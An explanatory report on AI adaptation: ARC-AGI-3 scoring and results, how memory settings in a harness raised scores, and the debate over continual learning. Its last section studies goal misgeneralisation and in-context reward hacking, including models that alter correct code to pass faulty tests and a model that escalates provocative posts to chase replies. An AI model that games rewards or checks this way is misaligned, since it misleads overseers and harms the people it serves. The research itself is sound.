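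The designers tried to limit how much a player's prior knowledge could help. The games use ideas that people acquire early in life, such as that objects persist and can collide, and contain no letters, numbers or familiar symbols. To check that two games differed enough, the designers tested whether one program could solve both and be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions. They rejected levels that random play could beat more than once in 10,000 tries, except for the easy first level that introduces each game.

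The foundation published 25 of the games. It uses another 55 to test commercial models and keeps the last 55 for its competition. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and, by design, have little in common with them. Leading models have to run on their developers' computers, so the developers could in principle record the 55 games used to test them. The foundation considers this risk small.

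The foundation also tested 486 members of the public in San Francisco, who tried 414 candidate games without instructions. Ten people attempted each game, and a game was eligible only if at least two of them completed every level on their first encounter. The foundation therefore describes the test as 100% solvable by humans, though a typical person may not be able to solve every game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average tester scored 48%.

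### How the score works

The score is based on action efficiency, and thinking doesn't count as an action, however long it takes. In the April 2026 revision of the paper, the score for one level is

S = [min(1.15, h/a)]²,

where a is the number of actions the agent took and h is the human baseline. To find h, the testers rank everyone who completed the level by number of actions and take the person in the middle. If people need 20 actions and the agent needs 40, then h/a = 0.5 and S = 0.25, so the agent earns 25% for that level. An agent that takes 20 actions earns 100%. The cap of 1.15 stops one lucky shortcut from dominating the result. (The paper's text gives 115% as the most a level can earn, but the printed formula squares the cap too, which makes it about 132%.)

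Later levels count for more in a game's score. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, each divided by 15. A game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, and the total score is the average over all games.

Under these rules, an agent's total score can differ widely from the share of games it finishes. An agent that finishes every level of every game but always takes twice as many actions as people scores 25%. An agent that matches people on the first three levels of each game and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%, without finishing any game.

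Under the same scoring, an agent that beat only the introductory level of each five-level game, as efficiently as a human, would score 1/15, or 6.7%. In March 2026, the best of the first models, Claude Opus 4.6, scored only 0.50%.

### Why the first scores were so low

To find out what was going wrong, the foundation examined 160 recorded runs by two later models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes three common failures.

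Most often, a model identified what an action did but not how to use it to reach the goal. In cd82, Opus identified by its fourth move that one key turned the bucket, and by its sixth that another released or picked up paint. It never combined the two actions into a plan to turn the bucket and then use the paint.

Models also mistook the games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as Breakout and wasted moves testing rules that did not apply. The broad training that helps language models elsewhere was a drawback here, because a superficial likeness to a familiar game could suggest a full set of wrong rules.

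In other runs, a model won a level despite misunderstanding how the game worked. Opus cleared the first level of a game called ka59 in 37 moves on the mistaken assumption that a click teleported its character. The second level required matching shapes and pushing objects, but Opus kept playing on that assumption and got no further.

These findings have some limits. Language models did the first round of analysis, which people then checked. GPT-5.5's explanations came from a special mode because the normal test did not return the model's reasoning.

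OpenAI found another cause in July 2026. The foundation's harness deleted a model's private reasoning after every move, though the model could still see its past moves and the short notes in its replies. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

OpenAI ran its model GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games with two settings changed. One kept the model's private reasoning from move to move, and the other used compaction, which summarises old material instead of deleting it. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI had an interest in the result, since it sells the interface that offers these settings and its model had just scored poorly. It switched the settings on one after the other and reports that each helped, but it gives a score only for the two together.

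The 38.3% also doesn't show whether GPT-5.6 Sol was better than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.2%. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the two scores, but Opus 5 earned its score on the hidden games, which are harder.

Chollet largely accepted OpenAI's point. He objected only to harnesses that were made for the benchmark or contained knowledge of it. He thought it was fair to use general settings available to all customers, as long as testers report the settings and the cost.

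The earlier low scores therefore came from models with severe memory loss. That could well explain why Opus never connected what it had learned at its fourth and sixth moves. It doesn't explain why the teleporting theory was carried from one level to the next when it should have been abandoned. Better memory alone would not have been enough either, because GPT-5.6 Sol still scored below OpenAI's estimate for the average person after the change.

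The software built around a model, called a harness, can also contain human solutions. Researchers at Duke University built a harness while working with three of the public games. On a variant of a game they had not used, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% with the harness and 0.0% without it, but on another game it scored 0.0% both ways. The foundation takes this as evidence that such harnesses help only with some games. The 97.1% score also shows that the model could read the screen and send moves well enough to win, so the test's format was not what held it back.

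### From 8% to nearly 100%

Scores rose very quickly in the second half of 2026. The table gives results on the hidden games used for commercial models.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score, % | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50 | Standard, with original instructions |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78 | Standard |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16 | Standard |
| Early September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | Standard |
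| Early September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9 | Provider Adapter |
| 29 September | GPT-6.1 Sol | 96.37 | Not stated |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.46 | Not stated |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72 | Not stated |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09 | Not stated |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00 | Not stated |

The *Standard* harness is the same for every developer's model, and a model keeps only the notes it writes in its replies. The *Provider Adapter* harness uses the developer's own memory features, which for Astra are preserved reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* accepts results from either harness. In its list of results, the foundation doesn't specify which harness produced the scores from 29 September onwards. Those scores seem likely to have come from the Provider Adapter harness, given the gap between Astra's two scores, but Astra's 62.7% is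 the highest score we can confidently attribute to the Standard harness.

Even the Standard results aren't perfectly comparable. According to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation reworded the instructions for its Opus 4.8 test to explicitly invite models to carry notes forward. To save money, it did not retest the six earlier models with the new wording.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's scores at each level of reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts. The last two columns give the cost of the whole run in thousands of dollars.

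| Reasoning effort | Standard, % | Provider Adapter, % | Standard, cost | Provider Adapter, cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 | 26 | 17 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 | 37 | 18 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | 41 | 19 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | 48 | 19 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 | 38 | 21 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 | 50 | 23 |

With its memory intact, Astra did nearly as well without extended reasoning as with it. On the Standard harness, it did better with no reasoning than with a little. One possible explanation is that a model with reasoning turned off works through the problem in its visible reply, which the harness keeps, while a model that reasons a little does more of that work in private reasoning, which is not kept.

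Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the scores came from different harnesses. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* correctly points this out, but its headline gives the harness too much credit, because the model must also have improved a great deal. With similar memory settings, GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3% on the easier public games. On the Standard harness, OpenAI's best score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in two months.

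Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports the objection that rival developers have no access to Astra's adapter. This makes the Standard score more useful for comparing models, but it is less relevant to whether Astra can adapt. Letting a player keep its own thoughts gives it no information about the game. An office worker would normally use Astra with its memory features on, so the adapter score is closer to what a user would get.

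With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra also used fewer actions than the median person on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. That median covers only people who completed the level. Once a leading model understood a game, it generally played about as efficiently as a person, although the foundation had expected models to need many more actions than people even after they could win.

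Astra's notes may be part of the explanation. It recorded objects, coordinates and rules in a shorthand it invented for each game. One line, for example, listed which mechanisms to lengthen or shorten, and in what order. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes Opus 5 translating tasks into algebra in July. In a separate trial in which Astra could run code, it built small programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote a route finder, added rules for combat and moving patrols, and checked the predictions against what appeared on the screen. In these cases a frozen model adapted through its context and external memory, as an earlier section described, and did something much more sophisticated than copying a pattern.

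### Does this mean that adaptation is solved?

When the test appeared in March, Chollet said that any rapid rise in scores would be real progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. The foundation defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently. The rise came within six months. It would be unreasonable to dismiss it, because a system that works out the aim and rules of dozens of unfamiliar games, in fewer moves than most people who solve them, has adapted to new environments in the ordinary sense of the words.

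It is harder to tell how unfamiliar the games were to the models. Chollet's definition of experience includes practice on related tasks before the test, but the ARC-AGI-3 score counts only moves made during it. A person who had never seen the games and a model that had practised on a million imitations would get the same score for the same moves. The foundation's paper acknowledges this risk and says its official leaderboard is for systems not specially prepared for the test. However, developers keep their training data secret, and the foundation's post on Astra doesn't discuss earlier practice on similar games.

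The hidden games reduce the risk because they use different mechanics from the 25 public ones. According to ARC Prize's (2026) summary of the competition's first stage, the developer of one open-source entry found that public games were an unreliable guide to his score on the hidden ones. But developers could also generate imitations with a wide range of mechanics, as XLand does with its rules. The best check would be a set of new games in another format, built after the models finished training. If scores stayed as high on those games, training on imitations would be a poor explanation for them.

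Results from other models show that the skill depends on more than solving grid puzzles. Inkling 2 Small, which Thinking Machines released in November 2026, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Some of that gap could come from its harness, which the foundation's list doesn't identify. Still, working out a rule from given examples is easier than deciding which experiment to try next, and the older tests never required choosing experiments.

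Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game. The foundation paid its human testers about $12.78 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one completed, so the model was roughly 20 times as expensive even if every person earned the bonus. The high cost is only weak evidence against the model's ability to adapt, and prices for a given level of performance tend to fall. But it shows how much the measure leaves out. The foundation chose to use a single count of moves in place of separate measures of data, time, computation and risk, so a system can improve its score by doing more computation between moves.

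A more lasting limit is that the games are deterministic: the same action in the same situation always has the same result, so one careful experiment can establish a rule permanently. The delivery robot has to try a lift several times to learn whether it is slow or was just busy, and the answer may change by next month. The games also pause while the player thinks, allow only a handful of actions and have a definite winning state, and a robot in a kitchen has none of these advantages. The terminal agents tested on altered computers at least had a stated goal, but they worked with ordinary software, where many more things can go wrong.

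ARC-AGI-3 also doesn't measure whether an agent retains what it has learned from one game to the next. Later levels of a game build on earlier ones, so the agent has to remember the rules for a few hundred moves, but it can forget everything before the next game without losing points. In the corridor example from the first section, the continual learner did better than the robot that started afresh each morning only from the second day on, and ARC-AGI-3 covers only the equivalent of the first day. Even an agent that remembered every earlier game perfectly would have little to carry over except general habits of exploration, because the designers made the games as different from one another as they could.

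To test retention, researchers could give an agent an old game, or a similar one, after many others and count how many moves it saved. The comparison of eight methods for updating models did something like this, but with a much smaller model, so we can't infer from it how Astra would do. We can't infer that from any ARC-AGI-3 score either.

The foundation likewise calls Astra's results "meaningful progress towards generalization" but does not claim that Astra is AGI. It had said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. It points out that the test is narrow in scope and format, has fixed and closed-ended mechanics and goals, and does not represent the complexity of the real world. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further at the model's release and suggested that people may later date the arrival of AGI to about this time and perhaps to this model.

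In the same September post, the foundation said it was exploring what its next tests should measure and how to evaluate open-ended innovation and self-improving systems. It did not name a successor or give a date. An open-ended test would be harder to score, because h/a is meaningful only when everyone agrees on what counts as finishing.

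## Do present methods lead to general adaptability, or is something missing?

When a language model works out an unfamiliar game in fewer moves than most people, its weights do not change. Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Some expect longer contexts and better notes to make up for it. Others think a model has to store what it learns in its weights, or that developers should start from something other than a language model. Several of the best-known arguments were made before GPT-6 Astra nearly completed ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026, so there are newer results to weigh them against.

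### Are long contexts and good notes enough?

*Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that even if nobody finds a good way to update a model's weights during use, long contexts, high-quality summaries and detailed documentation could let the model work as if it were learning on the job. This assumes that someone can record what a worker learns, and that a model can use whatever the record contains. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s Podcast With Richard Sutton* adds that a whole system can learn continually even if the language model inside it doesn't. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* leans the other way, but supports this view with a comparison to aeroplanes, which fly without flapping their wings.

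According to Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference*, context lengths have been growing 30-fold a year. Suppose an employee works 1,000 hours in six months and deals with 10,000 tokens of text an hour. The text comes to 10 million tokens, ten times a context window of one million. An hour of video takes about a million tokens, so a video record of all 1,000 hours would need a billion. At 30-fold growth a year, context windows would go from one million tokens to 10 million in about eight months, and to a billion in about two years.

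Memory is a harder constraint. Llama 3 70B, a model from 2024, stores about 320 kilobytes for each token in its context. For one user, ten million tokens would take up 3.2 terabytes, or 40 times the memory of an H100 chip. Newer designs need less, and summarizing the context reduces the total further. But Epoch AI warns that very long contexts could be too slow or expensive without much better hardware and algorithms.

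If this view is right, agents with frozen weights should keep getting better at longer jobs. The ARC-AGI-3 results support it, especially the large gain when OpenAI let its model keep its own reasoning. The agents that left most of their skill files unopened are evidence against it. So is an experiment with Hope's multi-speed memory, in which models had to learn the rare language Manchu and then another, Kalamang. A model that learned only in context largely lost its Manchu when it had to learn Kalamang. The same model with added blocks that changed their weights at three different rates kept nearly all of its Manchu.

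*You can’t imitation learn how to continual learn* takes up the earlier doubt about concepts that a model's weights don't support. It argues that a larger context doesn't help if the model can't represent the right idea. Nobody knows how far a frozen model could get in a new field of science by combining ideas it already has.

### Patel's case for learning in the weights

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, said in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* (2025) that he had spent more than a hundred hours building language-model tools for the show. He rated the models 5 out of 10 at jobs such as choosing clips from a transcript. They improved within a session after he showed them what he wanted, but lost that understanding when the session ended.

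He argues that people are useful at work mainly because they build up context, examine their failures and make small improvements with practice. He thinks written notes carry little of this, and compares relying on them to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away at the first mistake and handing the next one a page of instructions. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he adds that no fixed set of skills could automate even one job, because the judgement a job requires changes from day to day.

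The saxophone comparison is weaker for office work, where people can write down much of the knowledge and an agent can save an exact procedure as a program. But notes can fail there too. Patel found that the coding agent Claude Code often undid an improvement after its context was summarized, because the summary left out the reason for the change.

Patel doubts that more training before release would solve the problem, as he explains in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026). Reinforcement learning works best when a thousand copies of a model can attempt the same task from the same starting point. They can all try to fix the same faulty program, but they can't replay a court case or a new business, where the result may take years to appear. A model would have to learn such work from its limited experience on the job. Patel thinks the lessons must then go into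 the model's weights, partly because compression forces a learner to keep general ideas instead of a transcript. By his figures, Llama 3 70B stores 35 million times as much information per token in context as it retained per token of training text.

He suggests two ways to do it. A model could distil a week's work into its weights after the user approves the results. It could also "dream" by building a simulation of its workplace and practising there. He calls dreaming much more speculative, because a workplace is far harder to simulate than a game of Go.

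His forecasts have varied. In June 2025 he gave even odds that by 2032 an AI could learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. That December, in an essay quoted by the Dwarkesh Podcast, he wrote that human-level continual learning might take another 5 to 10 years. In his 2026 essay, he wrote that weekly distillation might exist by the end of 2027, but he gave no probability.

The ARC-AGI-3 results are weak evidence against Patel, because he expects fast progress on tasks like these games, which restart exactly the same way each time. Present products fit his argument fairly well. Cursor's model learns from more than 400 million requests a day, but it doesn't learn a different job for each customer. Engram, a start-up working on the problem, shares his view that a job's context should go into the weights. Its co-founder Jessy Lin says in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual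 Learning* that understanding new contexts is now a bigger limit on models than raw intelligence, though Engram has a commercial interest in that claim.

### Could the missing piece arrive suddenly?

*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* identifies the same gap as Patel but argues that it may be filled sooner. Models store an enormous amount of knowledge in their weights and can learn quickly from hundreds of pages in context, but they lack a way to transfer what they learn from the context to the weights. Prototypes such as Titans and Hope already do this on a small scale. An *overhang* is an ability that existing parts could supply as soon as someone connects them. The essay argues that general AI may be closer than most people assume if the prototypes scale up and no other major obstacle appears.

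The prototypes did well on some demanding tests. After fine-tuning, Hope answered more than 90% of questions correctly when the relevant facts were scattered through 10 million tokens. But finding facts in a long text is a small part of learning a job, and the largest model in these experiments had about 8 billion weights. Other obstacles also seem likely. In the comparison of eight updating methods, those that protected old knowledge best were poor at replacing facts that had changed.

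Patel expects slower progress even after the first success. He points out that developers were still improving in-context learning years after GPT-3.

### Learning from experience in a world too big to know

Richard Sutton, who developed temporal-difference learning, and David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, want experience to replace human text as the main source of learning. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that developers will soon have used up the best human data, and that such data cannot contain discoveries nobody has made. In their view, an agent's own experience has neither limit and becomes more informative as the agent improves. They predict that agents will learn over years from measurable results, such as a user's heart rate or exam marks, instead of a rater's opinion of each answer.

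Their main example is AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker. It reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Sutton also argues from the *big world hypothesis*, which holds that the world is far more complex than any agent in it, if only because it contains other agents. An agent's knowledge is therefore a rough approximation, and the agent does best by fitting that approximation to the part of the world it is in. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with Patel, he said new employees become useful in this way, by learning about clients and habits that nobody could have taught them in advance.

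The robot with one steering weight needs w = 1 in the first building and w = −1 in the second. If it spends equal time in each, the best fixed weight is 0, which gives a loss of 0.5 at every step. If it instead relearns after each move with a step size of 0.1, its loss starts at 2 and shrinks by 19% a step. Its total loss falls below that of the fixed weight after about 21 steps, so relearning is better if the robot stays in each building longer than that.

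A robot with a second weight and a way to recognise the buildings could remember both corrections. Sutton would answer that there are always more buildings than weights. That is surely true of the world as a whole, but an agent that runs one firm's payroll needs to know only a small part of it. The hypothesis also doesn't settle where an agent should store what it learns. Silver and Sutton's paper counts adaptation in context as learning from experience, while Sutton himself objects that a language model's weights never change in use.

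Sutton also told Patel that language models have no real goals and only predict what a person would say, so an unexpected event would not change them. Patel replied that a model working on a mathematics problem will abandon a bad approach and start again. Later results favour Patel on this point, because they show current models responding to surprises within a session. GPT-5.5 usually changed its strategy on altered computers, and Astra checked its predictions about games against the screen.

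Patel and Sutton also disagree about imitation. Patel cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that nobody could work out alone how to hunt and prepare a seal in the Arctic, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton accepted this but called imitation a small addition to trial-and-error learning, which people share with squirrels.

By 2026 the dispute had narrowed. Khurram Javed, who founded the company Oak Lab with Rich Sutton, said in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* that any amount of training before release is fine as long as the model keeps learning afterwards. But he doesn't think developers can add this ability to an existing model. In his and Sutton's design, the network learns a separate step size for each weight during its original training, so most weights hardly change when a new example arrives. Sutton calls forgetting "totally curable" by such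 methods and hopes to show this within a couple of years. They have not yet demonstrated it in a large language model.

Sutton would reject Patel's "dreaming" if people had to write the simulator, because any such simulation is tiny compared with the world. The interviewer pointed out that some driverless-car companies train mostly in simulation. Javed replied that engineers fix those simulators whenever they differ from the real road, and that an agent should learn its own simulator and correct it itself.

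Results since 2025 support Silver and Sutton's prediction better than they support Sutton's view of language models. Reinforcement learning on a model's own attempts has brought large gains, but developers got most of them by starting from language models, which Sutton had told Patel was the wrong place to start. Investors are also backing the alternative. Silver has left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, whose first funding round was reportedly around a billion dollars, according to *Era of Experience* (2026).

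### LeCun's case for learned world models

Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for many years, thinks language is the wrong base for an intelligent agent. In 2022 he argued that an agent instead needs a model that predicts the results of its actions, so that it can compare plans before it acts. He argued that text contains too little information about the physical world to teach such a model. He estimates that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes, roughly as much as all the text used to train a large language model.

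Since 2023 he has also argued that errors accumulate as a language model writes. If each token has a chance e of taking the answer off course, and the model can never return, the chance that an n-token answer stays on course is (1 − e)ⁿ. With e = 0.001, this is 37% for 1,000 tokens and less than 0.01% for 10,000. But models can notice and correct mistakes, and agents now finish jobs that take many thousands of tokens.

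LeCun's own design predicts a summary of what will happen instead of every pixel. If an encoder E turns the current view x and the later view y into lists of numbers, and a is the action taken between them, training reduces

‖P(E(x), a) − E(y)‖²,

where P is the predictor. Extra measures stop the encoder from giving every view the same summary, which would make prediction trivial. To plan, the system searches for actions whose predicted summary is closest to that of a picture of the goal.

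In June 2025 Meta tested this idea with V-JEPA 2, which learned from more than a million hours of video and then from less than 62 hours of robot recordings. It controlled robot arms in laboratories that were not in its training data, and Meta reported success rates of 65% to 80% when the arms picked up and moved unfamiliar objects. This is good evidence that watching video can replace much robot practice, though the tasks were short and confined to a table. Physical Intelligence's robots worked across whole kitchens, using models first trained on images and text, and web data helped them with unfamiliar objects.

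Richens and colleagues proved that an agent able to reach a wide range of long-term goals must contain a world model, which weakens the claim that language models lack one. LeCun's argument still has some force in the physical world, where nobody has shown that a language model meets the theorem's conditions and robots fail most attempts to screw in a light bulb. For work on a screen, the results of 2026 count heavily against it. In January 2025 he predicted that the current kind of language model would remain the core of AI systems for only three to five years, so that forecast can't be proved wrong before 2028.

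### Lampinen on learning that builds on itself

In *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, Andrew Lampinen says he thinks the field has spent too much effort on forgetting. Developers train a language model in several very different stages, and he argues that this would not work if each stage erased what the model learned in the one before. Even when a network seems to have forgotten a task, its inner layers often keep the knowledge, and retraining the output layers recovers it fairly easily.

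Javed's warning that a single new example can damage a model's old knowledge doesn't necessarily contradict Lampinen's evidence. Developers train on huge, mixed batches, whereas a deployed agent receives one stream of closely related events. Lampinen's evidence therefore applies better to a company that updates a model every few months than to a model that learns from one person all day.

He thinks present methods lack *cumulative learning*. A mathematician who knows hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster, and may come to understand the earlier ones better. Language models have trained on a vast number of tasks, yet they don't learn a new field as efficiently as one might expect from that training. Researchers could measure cumulative learning by comparing an experienced agent with a fresh copy on each new task. If the fresh copy needs 100 examples and the experienced agent needs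 50, earlier learning has halved the number of examples required. In a cumulative learner, this saving should grow from task to task.

The available results are mixed. The computer-use agent that learned five programs also improved on an unfamiliar email program, but it did worse on the last of the five than a copy trained only on that program. In ScienceWorld, skills from the electricity tasks barely helped agents when they began the classification tasks. Lampinen cautions that a system may not need continual learning to reach any particular goal, since a model could make a discovery in mathematics without learning the subject as efficiently as a mathematician does.

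### A new employee after six months

People on all sides of this debate keep returning to on-the-job learning. Patel's example is a video editor who, after six months, knows Patel's preferences, the channel and what works for its audience. Supporters of long contexts share this goal but expect a frozen model with good records to reach it. Researchers have tested some parts of the comparison.

| Part of the job | Existing evidence | Missing evidence |
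|---|---|---|
| Getting started in an unfamiliar setting | Games without instructions; jobs on altered computers | Unclear goals, colleagues, slow feedback |
| Learning the firm's software | Weight updates on up to six programs, in small models | Leading models on live systems |
| Keeping lessons between tasks | Notes, skill files and program libraries | Months of one firm's records |
| Keeping old skills while learning new ones | Short sequences of tasks, mostly in small models | Hundreds of changes in a leading model |
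| Learning one manager's taste | Patel's account of his own tools in 2025 | A controlled comparison with new staff |
| Learning faster because of earlier learning | A few mixed results | A saving that grows over many tasks |

The evidence is strongest for an agent's first day in a job and weaker after that. None of these experiments followed one agent in one job for six months. The human comparison is also imprecise, because six months is only what employers often say new staff take to become worth their pay.

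An employer could run the comparison by giving new staff and agents the same work and counting the corrections each needs every week. A fresh copy of the agent, without the notes or updated weights, should also do the sixth month's work, to check whether the work has become easier. The employer would have to keep the same starting model throughout, because a better model installed in the fourth month would reduce corrections in the same way as learning on the job. Few firms would want to do this, since developers now release new models so often.

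## How can an adaptive system pursue the wrong aim in a new environment?

An agent can find its way around a new environment well and still do the wrong thing. Suppose the delivery robot earns a reward in training each time it hands a parcel to the right person. In its first building, everyone works at a desk with a name plate, so the robot learns to take each parcel to the desk with the right name. In the second building, the desks also have name plates, but people sit wherever they like. The robot still reaches the named desks easily, but most of its parcels don't get to the right people.

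This failure is called *goal misgeneralisation*. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) defines it for an agent trained to maximise a reward R. In a changed environment, the agent still acts capably but earns little of R, because it appears to maximise a different reward, R′. For the robot, R counts parcels handed to the right person and R′ counts parcels taken to the right desk.

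*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) extends the definition to systems trained without rewards. It also requires that the system be able to do the intended task in the new environment, meaning that a better prompt or a little extra training would get it to do so. A "goal" here only describes behaviour, so the system doesn't have to want anything or represent the goal internally.

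A robot that kept getting stuck on the second building's doorsills would be incompetent, which is a different problem from having the wrong goal. If the company had mistakenly rewarded visits to desks, the robot would behave as in the example, but the fault would lie in the reward. To tell a bad reward from goal misgeneralisation, testers can check how the robot scores on its training reward in the new building. The score will be high if the robot is exploiting a badly specified reward and low if its goal has misgeneralised.

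To distinguish goal misgeneralisation from incompetence, Langosco and colleagues compare how probable the agent's path would be if it were pursuing some goal and if it were following a mechanical rule with no goal. In a small maze, a path to the goal's old location was millions of times more probable if the agent was pursuing a goal. The path of a policy that had got lost was more than ten times as probable under the mechanical rule. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so in most experiments researchers rely on watching what the agent does.

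### Moving the coin

The best-known experiment uses CoinRun, the platform game from the earlier study of training levels. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still dodged enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

The success rate alone does not reveal the problem, because an agent often hits the coin by accident as it runs. In the follow-up *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that this small difference may arise because the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten training runs and found that the agents earned almost the same reward when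 the coin was invisible.

It is harder to say what the agents were aiming for instead. To test whether they were running to the wall at the end of the level, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent ran straight through it all 114 times. But the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, so it had learned a different substitute for the coin than the part that chooses actions.

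The table gives other examples from the two papers.

| Source | Training | Change | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langosco and colleagues | A yellow line marks the goal of a maze | A yellow gem and a red line | Went to the gem 89% of the time (102 trials) |
| Langosco and colleagues | Reward for opening chests; twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chest |
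| Shah and colleagues | Reward for apples; monsters nearly always present during 25 steps | 200 steps, with the monsters soon gone | Kept collecting shields at the expense of apples |
| Shah and colleagues | A partner visits coloured spheres in the right order | The partner visits them in the wrong order | Followed the partner and scored far worse than random play |
| Shah and colleagues | Ten sums in the prompt, each with two unknowns | A sum with no unknowns | Asked "What's 6?" before answering |

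The agent that followed its partner received its past rewards as part of its input, so it had the information it needed to change its behaviour. Instead, it navigated skilfully and lost points at one sphere after another, while random play would have scored about zero. When the researchers flipped its view upside down, it got stuck, which did less harm.

A language model can pick up the wrong aim from its prompt even when its weights are fixed. Gopher, a model with 280 billion weights, had to work out sums that could contain unknown variables, whose values it could ask the user for. The prompt explicitly told it to give the answer once it knew all the variables, but all ten examples in the prompt included questions to the user. Gopher handled sums with one or three unknowns correctly, but when there were none, it still asked a question.

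Shah and colleagues also describe an agent that cut down the trees its later reward depended on while its weights were still changing. They designed many of their examples to produce the failure, so the examples show that it can happen but not how often. The case of the misleading partner is stronger evidence because it turned up in an agent built for another purpose.

### Why the training data cannot settle the aim

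Two policies that act identically in every training situation get the same score, so training gives no reason to prefer either.

Shah and colleagues illustrate this with an assistant that learns to book flights from Alice's past choices. It scores each flight by adding a weight for each unit of price, a weight for each stop and a weight for flying at night. Alice's true weights are −1, −5 and −3, since she dislikes all three. The assistant happens to learn 1, −5 and 2, which would suit someone who likes expensive night flights. The first three rows below show a choice Alice made, and the last two show a new, invented one.

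| Flight | Score with Alice's weights | Score with the learned weights |
|---|---|---|
| Non-stop at night, price 7 (Alice's choice) | −10 | 9 |
| One stop at night, price 4 | −12 | 1 |
| One stop by day, price 8 | −13 | 3 |
| New: non-stop by day, price 4 | −4 | 4 |
| New: non-stop at night, price 9 | −12 | 11 |

Both sets of weights rank Alice's flight first because it was the only non-stop option. They lead to different choices when two non-stop flights are available. Even ten thousand more bookings with only one non-stop option would not reveal the error.

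Which aim the network learns then depends on its random starting weights and on which patterns it learns most easily. Langosco and colleagues expect the network to learn a substitute aim when the substitute relies on simpler features than the real aim or brings more frequent feedback. For example, "move right" is simpler than "find the coin", and an agent picks up keys more often than it opens chests.

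An agent can learn the wrong aim even when that aim doesn't fit the training rewards exactly. The agent that hoarded shields received rewards for apples and never for shields, so its training data contained the information that separates the two aims. It still learned to prefer shields because doing so worked well enough during the first 25 steps.

### Feedback loops within a session

A frozen model can also start with a reasonable aim and take it too far. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) points out that models can exploit flaws in a reward during use as well as in training. If the feedback measures only part of what people care about, each round can push the model further towards that part. Pan and colleagues called this *in-context reward hacking* in 2024.

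Suppose the delivery company has a language model write one social-media post a day and asks it to increase the number of replies. Each morning the harness adds the earlier posts and their reply counts to the context. A sharper post got more replies, so the model writes an even sharper one. A post of sharpness t gets 20 + 10t replies and drives away t² customers, and the company would give up three replies to keep one customer.

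| Day | t | Replies | Customers lost | Replies − 3 × customers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 2 | 1 | 30 | 1 | 27 |
| 3 | 2 | 40 | 4 | 28 |
| 4 | 3 | 50 | 9 | 23 |
| 5 | 4 | 60 | 16 | 12 |
| 6 | 5 | 70 | 25 | −5 |

The reply count rises every day, but the value to the company peaks on day 3 and is negative by day 6. A tester who stopped after three days would have approved the system. The company gave the model an incomplete target, and the loop amplified the effect of that small omission. Because the target itself was incomplete, this is closer to a badly specified reward than to goal misgeneralisation.

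Recent models still have related problems. *COBALT* (2026) gave models wrong test results for the programs they were writing. The models could not alter the tests, so the right response was to leave a correct program unchanged. Even the latest models often changed their code to satisfy the faulty tests. Training on examples with wrong tests helped with some of these failures but not all.

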